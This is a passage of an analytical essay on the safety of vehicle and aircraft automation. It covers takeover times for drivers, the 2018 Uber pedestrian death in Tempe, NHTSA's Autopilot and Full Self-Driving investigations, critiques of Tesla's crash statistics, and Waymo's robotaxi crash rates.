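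Duplicate equipment doesn't protect against a mistake in the software that combines its outputs. In October 2008, a Qantas A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air-data units had sent brief false spikes in its angle-of-attack data, and two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart got past the filter in the flight-control computers. The other two units were working, but the flaw was in how the computers processed the data, and every A330 and A340 had it.

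The two cases also differed in how quickly the manufacturer and regulators learned of the problem. The evening before Lion Air 610 crashed, another MAX flight was frightening but killed nobody, much like the JetBlue upset. The crew's report omitted the most important symptoms, so neither Boeing nor the FAA learned of it in time. Airbus and the regulators heard about the JetBlue upset at once because passengers were injured and a computer fault was recorded.

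Grounding the A320 also cost far less. Airlines could restore an earlier version of the software with a long service record, and most had each aircraft out of service for only a few hours. Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS to restore, so grounding the MAX meant storing the fleet until a new design was ready. This difference in cost does not excuse the delay in grounding the MAX, but it helps explain why regulators acted much faster in 2025, after a far milder event.

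Fast action matters more as a fleet grows:

expected crashes from a shared defect = chance of a crash per flight × flights before the defect is removed

If each aircraft flies four times a day, a defect that causes one crash per 500,000 flights would cause a crash about every 320 days in a fleet of 390, and about every 21 days in a fleet of 6,000. The larger fleet would have made about 700,000 flights in the 29 days between the JetBlue upset and Airbus's alert, roughly as many as the MAX made before it was grounded. If L104 had been as dangerous as MCAS, even that quick response would probably have come after another crash.

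The A320 fleet was also partly lucky. EASA's worst case was an elevator movement strong enough to overload the aircraft's structure, and one mild upset isn't enough to estimate how likely that was. A solar storm could have caused faults on many aircraft at once. On 11 November, before Airbus issued its alert and while airlines were still flying with L104, a storm raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its usual level, the highest in almost 20 years.

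## How well drivers supervise partial automation

The crew of Air France 447 had more than four minutes between the autopilot's disconnection and the impact, while a driver supervising a car on a freeway may have three seconds. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to failures that develop this quickly, but Level 2 driver assistance leaves many of them to the driver.

A Level 2 driver must step in without waiting for a request. A takeover has several steps. The driver notices that something is wrong, looks at the road, works out what is happening, decides whether to brake or steer, and moves hands and feet to do it. The car keeps moving throughout:

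distance covered before the driver acts = speed × takeover time

At 30 metres per second, or about 67 miles per hour, a car travels 90 metres during a 3-second takeover. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, so the driver needs about 154 metres to stop. A driver who was already watching and brakes after 1 second needs about 94 metres.

### Takeover times in experiments

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Nearly all the participants sat in a simulator that drove itself until a warning or a hazard required them to take control. The studies reported 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions. These averages ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

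Some studies changed one condition and kept the rest the same, which gives the best evidence of what slows drivers down:

| Change in conditions | Change in average takeover time | Distance at 30 metres per second |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer | 40 metres more |
| More time available before the hazard | 1.35 seconds longer | 41 metres more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter | 30 metres less |
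| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds shorter | 17 metres less |
| An audible request instead of a purely visual one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds shorter | 42 metres less |

Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time, because they first check their mirrors or adjust their position. A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one. Fast takeovers can be dangerous, as in some of the studies, where drivers under time pressure reacted quickly but braked or steered too violently. In the most urgent situations, mostly those with 8 seconds or less before a collision, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to resume control.

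These averages probably make drivers look better than they are on the road. Participants in an experiment expect something to happen, and many took over several times in one session. The averages also leave out people who never reacted. Crashes come mainly from the slowest drivers, including those who have fallen asleep, so Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk or set a safe warning time.

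### Unannounced failures and the Uber crash in Tempe

Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without a takeover request. If a Level 2 system fails to detect an obstacle on the road, it can drive toward it without warning the driver. The driver then has to notice the danger unaided, and one who is looking elsewhere may not do so before the impact.

Both situations occurred on one drive in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. Uber was testing an experimental automated driving system in a modified Volvo XC90. The system was meant to drive a set route by itself, but an operator in the driver's seat had to supervise it, much as a Level 2 driver does. During the drive, the system announced that it was disengaging, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. She soon switched the system back on. About 19 minutes after the announcement, the car struck and killed a woman who was pushing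 a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What happened in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle outside the car's path | It continued at 44 mph. |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | No response |
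| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | No response |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | The software registered an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | An alert sounded, and the software started a gradual slowdown. |
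| 0.02 | | The operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph. |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It also didn't allow for pedestrians trying to cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. The delay used up about 19 of the last 22 metres. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision entirely. It was too late for that, so the software did not brake hard even to reduce the impact. The operator was supposed to handle such emergencies, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

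Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own equipment switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when a British test centre ran the standard car on a closed course, it also avoided a dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on.

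The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, the last time starting 6 seconds before impact, and looked up again 5 seconds later. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for cutting the crew from two operators to one and for rarely checking the cabin videos that would have revealed phone use.

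The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect the woman and start to respond. The 2.25-second average for urgent takeovers is near the short end of that range, so an attentive driver would probably have prevented the death, but with little time to spare.

The case is extreme, since few drivers watch videos at the wheel. But the operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. This fits Bainbridge's argument.

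### Attention after weeks of use

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has studied how drivers' behavior changes as they use partial automation. Its *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. That ratio is so high partly because people seldom let go of the wheel when driving manually. Drivers' behavior changed less with adaptive cruise control alone, which controls speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver.

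IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two later month-long studies, one of which, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave 29 volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist. They were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do something else with their eyes and hands when the system was on. CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction* reports that the researchers split the volunteers into three groups, which had the standard software, better lane centring and improved attention reminders, respectively. Distraction rose during the month in the first two groups but stayed about level in the third. IIHS found that the third group was still distracted for more than 30 percent of the time it used the system. The groups were small, and the researchers couldn't say whether the software caused the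 differences.

The other study followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot. None had used partial automation before. They covered over 12,000 miles with the system on and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 3 miles, according to Fast Company Middle East. They responded in about 3 seconds on average, usually by nudging the steering wheel. Many quickly learned the timing of the warnings. A driver could therefore respond promptly to a warning without having checked the road.

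Distraction doesn't necessarily cause more crashes. Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and they may use it mostly on easy stretches of road where they would have glanced at their phones anyway. The car also keeps its lane and following distance while they look away. We need crash rates to tell whether this help outweighs the distraction.

### Crash rates with partial automation and with emergency braking

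In *Convenience or safety system?*, an IIHS study, Cicchino (2024) used police reports from 17 states to compare cars that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance equipment. This equipment includes automatic emergency braking, which brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver doesn't, and lane-departure prevention, which briefly steers a drifting car back. Cicchino focused on rear-end and lane-departure crashes on freeways, where partial automation should help most, and adjusted for drivers' age and sex, the state and the model year.

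Nissan Rogues with emergency braking alone had about half the rear-end crash rate of Rogues without it. Rogues with partial automation as well did better still, but the improvement also appeared where drivers would seldom have the system on:

| Nissan Rogues with partial automation compared with those that had only crash avoidance | Freeways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes | 26% lower (95% interval 0 to 45%) | 43% lower (20 to 59%) |
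| Lane-departure crashes | 25% lower (0 to 44%) | 31% lower (7 to 49%) |

Something about the cars or their owners other than partial automation probably explains much of the difference. If partial automation had prevented these crashes, the difference should have been largest on freeways and mostly absent on slow roads. Buyers who paid for the option may have driven more carefully or driven more of their miles on freeways. Better headlights may also have helped, since the difference in lane-departure crashes on freeways was larger in the dark. On BMWs, partial automation was associated with an 11 percent lower lane-departure crash rate, which could easily be due to chance.

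These results show no clear fall in crashes, so they offer no reduction in frequency to weigh against any rise in severity. Cicchino also didn't separate crashes by how badly people were hurt, so the study can't show whether the remaining ones were worse. The results don't show that partial automation is useless, because the numbers were small, the cars had early versions of the system, and Cicchino didn't know for any crash whether it was on. They also don't show that distraction raised the crash rate.

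Insurance claims support the same conclusion. The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organisation, found that emergency braking with collision warning reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8 percent on Nissans and 13 percent on BMWs. Adding partial automation did not reduce claims significantly further, according to IIHS. BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control showed a 25 percent reduction, but Cicchino found that these cars had a more capable version of emergency braking, so the cruise control may not explain the difference. A newer study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, reported in Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026), also found fewer claims with crash-avoidance features, and larger benefits as Mazda bundled and updated them.

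Emergency braking, which backs up a driver who is still driving, reduces rear-end crashes by about half across several American studies. Partial automation relies on the driver to back it up. Suppose, with invented figures, that an ordinary driver misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and emergency braking catches half of those misses, leaving 1 in 20,000. If a partial automation system misses 1 hazard in 1,000, its driver must catch 95 percent of its misses to match that. An attentive driver might do much better, but one who often looks at a phone might not. Cars with partial automation usually have emergency braking too, but the two systems often use similar sensors, so both may miss the same obstacle.

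Even a very good system could prevent only a limited share of crashes. Cicchino calculates that unintentional lane departures and rear-end collisions on interstates made up 6 percent of police-reported crashes in the United States in 2021. If drivers used partial automation for half of their interstate miles, it could prevent at most about 3 percent of crashes, and emergency braking and lane-departure prevention already stop some of these.

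IIHS's president, David Harkey, is somewhat more optimistic. He says in WTOP News' *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026) that partial automation can improve safety too, though he worries that it will encourage distraction. A study of Cadillac drivers that Cicchino cites partly supports him. It found that hard braking was less common with General Motors' Super Cruise on than with manual driving or adaptive cruise control in similar conditions. But hard braking is only a rough proxy for crashes, because a driver who misses a hazard may not brake at all.

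### What driver monitoring can and can't fix

Driver monitoring can miss inattention, which weakens the argument carmakers can make that these results reflect poor supervision and that better monitoring would solve the problem. Steering-wheel sensors detect whether the driver is holding or turning the wheel, but a driver can do that while reading a message. Cameras can detect where the driver's face and eyes are pointing, but not whether the driver has understood the traffic ahead.

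IIHS tested the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems in 2024. None earned the top rating, and only Lexus's Teammate earned the second-highest, "acceptable" (Claims Journal, *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*, 2024). InsuranceNewsNet's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that BMW's system did not react when testers covered the driver's face or the camera, and that the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera, though both detected when the driver let go of the wheel. Ford's systems gave an immediate alert when testers covered the face or the camera, but did not detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else.

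Ford's hands-free BlueCruise was also involved in two fatal crashes in 2024. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at nearly 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the middle lane of a freeway at night. The driver had been looking for a charging station, and investigators found no sign that he or the car had tried to brake or swerve, according to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. The crash shows that a cabin camera monitoring the driver doesn't guarantee a response to a stopped car. At an NTSB hearing on the two crashes in March 2026, the agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, called systems like BlueCruise convenience features. Two crashes can't show how often monitoring fails, and prosecutors charged the driver in the other crash, in Philadelphia, with homicide while driving under the influence.

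Steering that lets drivers make small corrections without switching the system off may also help. In an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, those with such systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely to take their hands off the wheel in some situations, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. But the survey relied on what owners said they did, and people who like to keep hold of the wheel may choose different cars from people who don't.

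The Tempe crash suggests how much driver monitoring could help. A camera-based alarm set to sound after 3 seconds of looking away would have gone off about 3 seconds before impact. An operator who took the average 2.25 seconds for an urgent takeover and then braked fully would have hit the woman at roughly 25 mph instead of 39. The operator also looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, seven times for at least 3 seconds, so a system that ended the test drive after repeated warnings would have stopped the car before it reached the woman. In privately owned cars, the equivalent would be to slow down safely and lock the driver out of the automation after repeated lapses. This could work even if drivers react slowly, but only if a nudge of the wheel or a quick look up doesn't count as paying attention.

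## The crash record of Tesla Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports under the Standing General Order, about 85 percent of the industry's total, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), part of an investigation by the electric-car news site Electrek. The public versions contain almost no information about what happened in each crash, and none include how far Tesla's cars travelled.

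Tesla sells two Level 2 products. Autopilot combines cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla intends it only for highways. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also works on city streets, where it follows a route, makes turns and stops for traffic lights. It relies on cameras and does not use radar.

Both products require constant supervision. Tesla's website says so in the fine print, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, has suggested otherwise. He told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text while driving, according to a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished. A month later he said FSD users could text "depending on context of surrounding traffic" (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026), although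 nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 because Teslas had hit stopped emergency vehicles in 11 crashes (*Autopilot & First Responder Scenes*, 2022). By June 2022 it had counted 14 such crashes, with 15 injuries and one death, and it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage it must complete before it can seek a recall.

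When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on at or shortly before impact. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them by type:

| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left its lane | 145 | 0 |
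| The driver cancelled Autosteer, apparently without realising it | 111 | 0 |
| NHTSA excluded the crash from its findings | 489 | 16 |

The excluded crashes include 165 in which another driver was at fault, 131 with too little data to judge, and 75 involving an early version of FSD. The other 467 crashes caused 14 deaths and 54 injuries, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency's closing summary.

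The frontal crashes were often severe because neither Autopilot nor the driver reacted, so the car hit the obstacle at speed. Of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view, the time was at least 5 seconds in 59 and less than 2 seconds in only 8. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 150 metres in 5 seconds, which is about the distance needed for a driver to take over in 3 seconds and then brake to a stop. Yet in 82 percent of the crashes with braking data, the driver braked in the last second before impact or not at all.

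These figures leave out drivers who saw a stopped fire engine in time and steered around it, so they don't measure how likely a driver is to fail to take over.

The 111 crashes with a cancelled Autosteer came from a design in which turning the wheel firmly enough switched off Autosteer but left cruise control on. A driver who missed the change was then in a car that held its speed but no longer steered. This is the kind of mode confusion that contributed to the Asiana crash at San Francisco. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came within 5 seconds of Autosteer switching off. The competing systems that NHTSA tested avoided this problem by pausing while the driver corrected the steering and then resuming automatically.

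NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier because its system was capable and easy to switch on but had weak checks on the driver's attention. Drivers had crashed while satisfying those checks.

### The recall and the query into its remedy

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By January 2026 about 98.8 percent of the cars had the update, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

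That percentage is the share of cars that received the update. NHTSA closed the original investigation and, on the same day, opened a query into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the same three types after the update, none with a recorded injury. Part of the remedy, a new way of switching on Autopilot, was optional. Owners had to look for it in a menu, and NHTSA found that they could change the setting while driving. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA's testers covered the cabin camera, they saw no difference in when warnings began before and after the update.

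The tests are better evidence against the remedy than the 20 crashes. Even a very effective update would leave some crashes among two million cars, and NHTSA would need the miles driven before and after the update to tell whether crashes had become rarer. The query was still open in May 2026.

On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, past cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, though investigators had not confirmed that FSD was in use. The crash closely resembles the ones that led to the Autopilot investigation five years earlier.

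### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury has assigned Tesla a percentage of the blame for one such crash. In 2019, a driver in Key Largo was using Autopilot when he reached for a phone he had dropped. His car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver was solely responsible because he was looking away and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's speed control.

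In August 2025 the jury assigned 33 percent of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to the driver. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

The 33 percent is a judgment about fault in a single case, so it can't be used to estimate how often Autopilot causes crashes. Shares of blame must add up to 100 percent, even when either party could have prevented the crash alone. An attentive driver could have prevented this one, and so could a system that stopped for the junction or refused to run for a driver who wasn't watching the road. Tesla has settled several similar cases on undisclosed terms, so the verdict may not be typical.

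### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility and at red lights

NHTSA opened an investigation of FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its cameras were impaired or warned the driver only immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

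Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", but Tesla's system failed with almost no sign of trouble. Drivers in urgent situations take 2.25 seconds on average to resume control, so an alert just before impact comes too late for them to act. Tesla drivers could see the fog or glare, but they could not tell how badly it affected the cameras.

Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also told NHTSA that it could not consistently identify all such crashes because of limits in its data and labelling. NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine. NHTSA (2026) is now examining how well the update detects poor visibility, which cars can use it and which already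 have it.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, covering 2.88 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. It started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla using FSD entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle, and four of those crashes caused injuries, according to a Xinhua report in Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA is also examining how FSD behaves at railway crossings.

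Human drivers run red lights too, but these failures are unusually hard for a supervising driver to catch because a car about to run a light looks much like one about to brake late. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may be in the junction before finding out.

Both FSD investigations were still active when Reuters reviewed them in May 2026. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that in June NHTSA began investigating a crash in Texas in which a Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver had told sheriff's deputies he was using driver assistance. NHTSA is also investigating how Tesla reports its crashes.

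### What the monthly crash reports can show

Tesla reported 135 driver-assistance crashes for March 2026, 207 for May, 209 for June and 236 for July, its highest monthly total (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Four of the July crashes were fatal and killed seven people. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*) described further deaths that the same investigation had matched to Tesla's filings.

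Without mileage data, the 75 percent rise between March and July doesn't show that crashes became more frequent per mile. Lambert concedes that Tesla probably has more driver-assistance miles than any other carmaker. Tesla also learns of more crashes through telemetry than most of its competitors, but NHTSA concluded that this explains only some of the difference in how many crashes they report.

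Tesla's reports are also incomplete. The company mostly receives data on crashes that set off an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device. It gets no data if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks the antenna, so it can miss even severe crashes.

Most of the fatal reports have the status "Verified Engaged", which means Tesla's data show the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, but not necessarily at impact. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres in that time. In August 2026 a Tesla crossed a grassy median in New Jersey and killed the driver of an oncoming car. UA.News' *Tesla confirms assistance system before fatal New Jersey crash* (2026) points out that the Tesla's driver may have taken over before the car left the road.

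The crash narrative could often resolve the question, but Tesla withholds it as confidential business information in 99.9 percent of its reports, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its operating domain. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives. Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show what the public can't learn without them. In each, one in Arizona and one in Florida, a Tesla stopped on a freeway at night and another vehicle struck it. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* gives two possible explanations. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a dangerous defect. Or it may have correctly stopped the car because the driver had fallen asleep or become ill and wasn't responding.

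Even without mileage data, the reports show that certain kinds of crash happen and give a minimum count of them. They can also correct accounts of individual crashes. After a fatal collision at a New Jersey stop sign in July 2025, police said the driver had failed to stop, and local news reports did not mention driver assistance. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's own filing on the crash lists the driver-assistance system as on.

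### Tesla's comparison of miles per crash

Tesla does have the mileage and uses it to claim a large safety benefit. In 2025 its finance chief and the chair of its board said that a car on FSD was 10 times safer than a human driver. Musk later claimed 85 percent fewer crashes in a chart he showed shareholders. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters considered the result misleading marketing.

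Much of the claimed benefit came from using two definitions of a crash. Tesla counted its own crashes only if an air bag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for all crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of them too mild to set off an air bag. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using only air-bag crashes, the advantage fell from 10 times to about three times. Tesla's revised claim of seven times has the same flaw, and a similar threefold reduction would leave an advantage of a little more than two times.

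Benedetti doesn't accept that FSD makes driving three times safer either, because the comparison has other flaws. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average American vehicle. Newer cars from any maker are more likely to have automatic emergency braking, which cuts rear-end crashes by about half. People who buy new Teslas may also drive differently from the average motorist.

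Tesla's older figures give an idea of how much the cars and their owners affect accident rates. *Accident rate for Tesla 80% lower than US average with FSD* (The Driven, 2023) reports a national average of 1.53 accidents per million miles, compared with 0.68 for Teslas without driver assistance and 0.31 for Teslas using FSD away from highways. The rate with FSD was about a fifth of the national average, but the rate for Teslas without assistance was already less than half of it, so FSD itself could account for at most about a 2.2-fold reduction.

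The mix of roads can also make a useless system look good, because highways have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose, with invented figures, that Teslas crash 0.2 times per million miles on highways and once per million in cities, whether or not the system is on. If drivers do 90 percent of their assisted miles on highways but only 30 percent of their manual miles, the crash rate will be 0.28 with the system and 0.76 without it, so the system will seem 2.7 times safer although it has no effect. Tesla's figures for the third quarter of 2025 have this problem. Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment* reports them as one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot, a system for highway driving, and one per 993,000 miles without it.

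Tesla has since published results by road type. It claims 45 percent fewer major collisions with FSD on highways, 69 percent on arterial roads, 50 percent on urban roads and 40 percent on local streets, according to EVWire. If the comparison is with manually driven Teslas, it removes most of the problems with vehicle age and road mix. The remaining advantage is 1.7 to 3.2 times, well below seven or 10 times.

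Even on the same type of road, drivers choose when to use the system. Research on driver assistance suggests that they often avoid it in complicated traffic, which leaves the hardest miles in the manual total. The comparison could also be biased against FSD if people switch it on because they are tired or drunk.

Another problem is how to count crashes soon after a driver takes over. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the previous 5 seconds, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers badly and the driver takes over but crashes 6 seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual crash. NHTSA's Autopilot data suggest that the 5-second limit matters less than the choice of roads. Most drivers in the frontal crashes reacted in the last second or not at all, and at most 12 of the 55 crashes in which Autosteer was cancelled would have fallen outside a 5-second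 limit.

Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, concluded in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that Tesla's claims had so many flaws that nobody could learn anything useful from them. That criticism is fair for the comparison with the average American car. The results by road type deserve more weight, but outsiders can't check those results because Tesla keeps the underlying crash data secret and doesn't seek peer review.

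Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The company acknowledges in its safety report that poor connections and damaged equipment can keep it from recording some events. KQED reported in 2024 that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive by itself. That statement undercuts the claim that FSD is safer than a human driver, because the crash rate with FSD leaves out every crash that a supervising human prevented.

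### The figure that could settle the question

The most useful figure would be severe crashes per mile with FSD on, compared with the same models driven manually on similar roads, at similar times and in similar weather. It would have to include every crash in which FSD was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Comparing crash rates over all miles driven by cars with and without an FSD subscription would also capture any crashes that Tesla wrongly counts as manual, though subscribers may differ from other owners.

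Tesla holds the mileage and most of the crash data. NHTSA receives unredacted crash reports and can demand more during an investigation, but its standing order does not require carmakers to report mileage. In a letter published in June (Senator Markey's office, 2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the agency to require carmakers to disclose miles travelled, road types and the data behind any public safety claim. They also asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's statistics. NHTSA has described the order as an early-warning system that was not designed to compare companies. When Reuters asked about Tesla's claims, the agency referred the question to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

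Tesla has enough data for a reasonably precise answer. It reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles with FSD in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. With that many collisions, chance would shift the rate by only about 7 percent either way. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the same distance would result in about 48 deaths. Newer cars on safer roads should have fewer, but the expected number would still be large enough to show a big difference in either direction. Outsiders can't make the comparison, because the redacted reports don't show whether a car was using FSD or Autopilot.

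Tesla's tests in Europe cover far too few miles to measure the rate of severe crashes. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, reports no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of driving by its engineering fleet. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as one collision per 264,000 miles, about 20 times the rate of major collisions that Tesla reports for North American owners.

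### Whether the crashes are rarer or worse

The public record doesn't show whether Autopilot or FSD lowers the crash rate. Tesla's figures by road type suggest a real reduction, but the studies of other brands' partial automation found no clear benefit beyond what emergency braking provides.

By a rough comparison, Autopilot's crashes may be no more likely to be fatal than other crashes that set off air bags. Of the 956 crashes in NHTSA's review, 29 were fatal, or 3 percent. That is about six times the share for all police-reported crashes, which Kalra and Paddock's national figures imply is about 0.5 percent. But Tesla mostly learns of crashes that set off air bags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that air bags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. If all the fatal police-reported crashes were among that 18 percent, about 3 percent of air-bag crashes would be fatal, the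 same share as for Autopilot.

The match is partly a coincidence. Some fatal crashes, such as those that kill pedestrians, don't set off an air bag, so the true share for ordinary drivers is lower than 3 percent. But people use Autopilot mainly on fast roads, where crashes are more likely to be fatal. The difference in reporting thresholds could therefore explain most or all of the apparent rise in severity.

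Autopilot could still make some crashes worse. About 6 percent of the frontal crashes were fatal, compared with none of the 256 crashes of the other two types that NHTSA blamed on inattention or misuse. If Autopilot makes drivers look away for longer, some who would otherwise have braked late and hit an obstacle at 30 mph will hit it at 70. But drivers without Autopilot also look at their phones and fail to brake. Testing whether Autopilot makes crashes more severe would require comparing impact speeds in similar crashes with and without it, and Tesla's cars record such data.

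Autopilot introduced a new type of failure, in which a driver unknowingly cancels the automatic steering while the car keeps its speed. NHTSA attributed 111 crashes to this failure, none of them fatal. All 14 deaths that NHTSA linked to misuse of Autopilot came from a much older kind of crash, in which a car hits something its driver should have seen.

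## Robotaxi crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its robotaxis' mileage and a list of their crashes, whereas Tesla doesn't release the data needed to check its safety claims about its driver assistance. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, so there is no driver to correct the car's mistakes.

By the end of June 2026 the cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car), according to Waymo. Almost 90 percent of them were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and the rest in Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It gives the difference as a number and as a percentage, which together imply the counts. For injury crashes, 841 fewer is a reduction of 82.1 percent:

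expected crashes = 841 ÷ 0.821 = 1,024

actual crashes = 1,024 − 841 = 183

| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The published rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles gives 182 crashes, so the figures agree apart from rounding. With only three severe crashes, the estimate is uncertain, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even the upper end is 85 percent below the 58 expected. If the benchmark is sound, severe crashes have become much rarer per mile.

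### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

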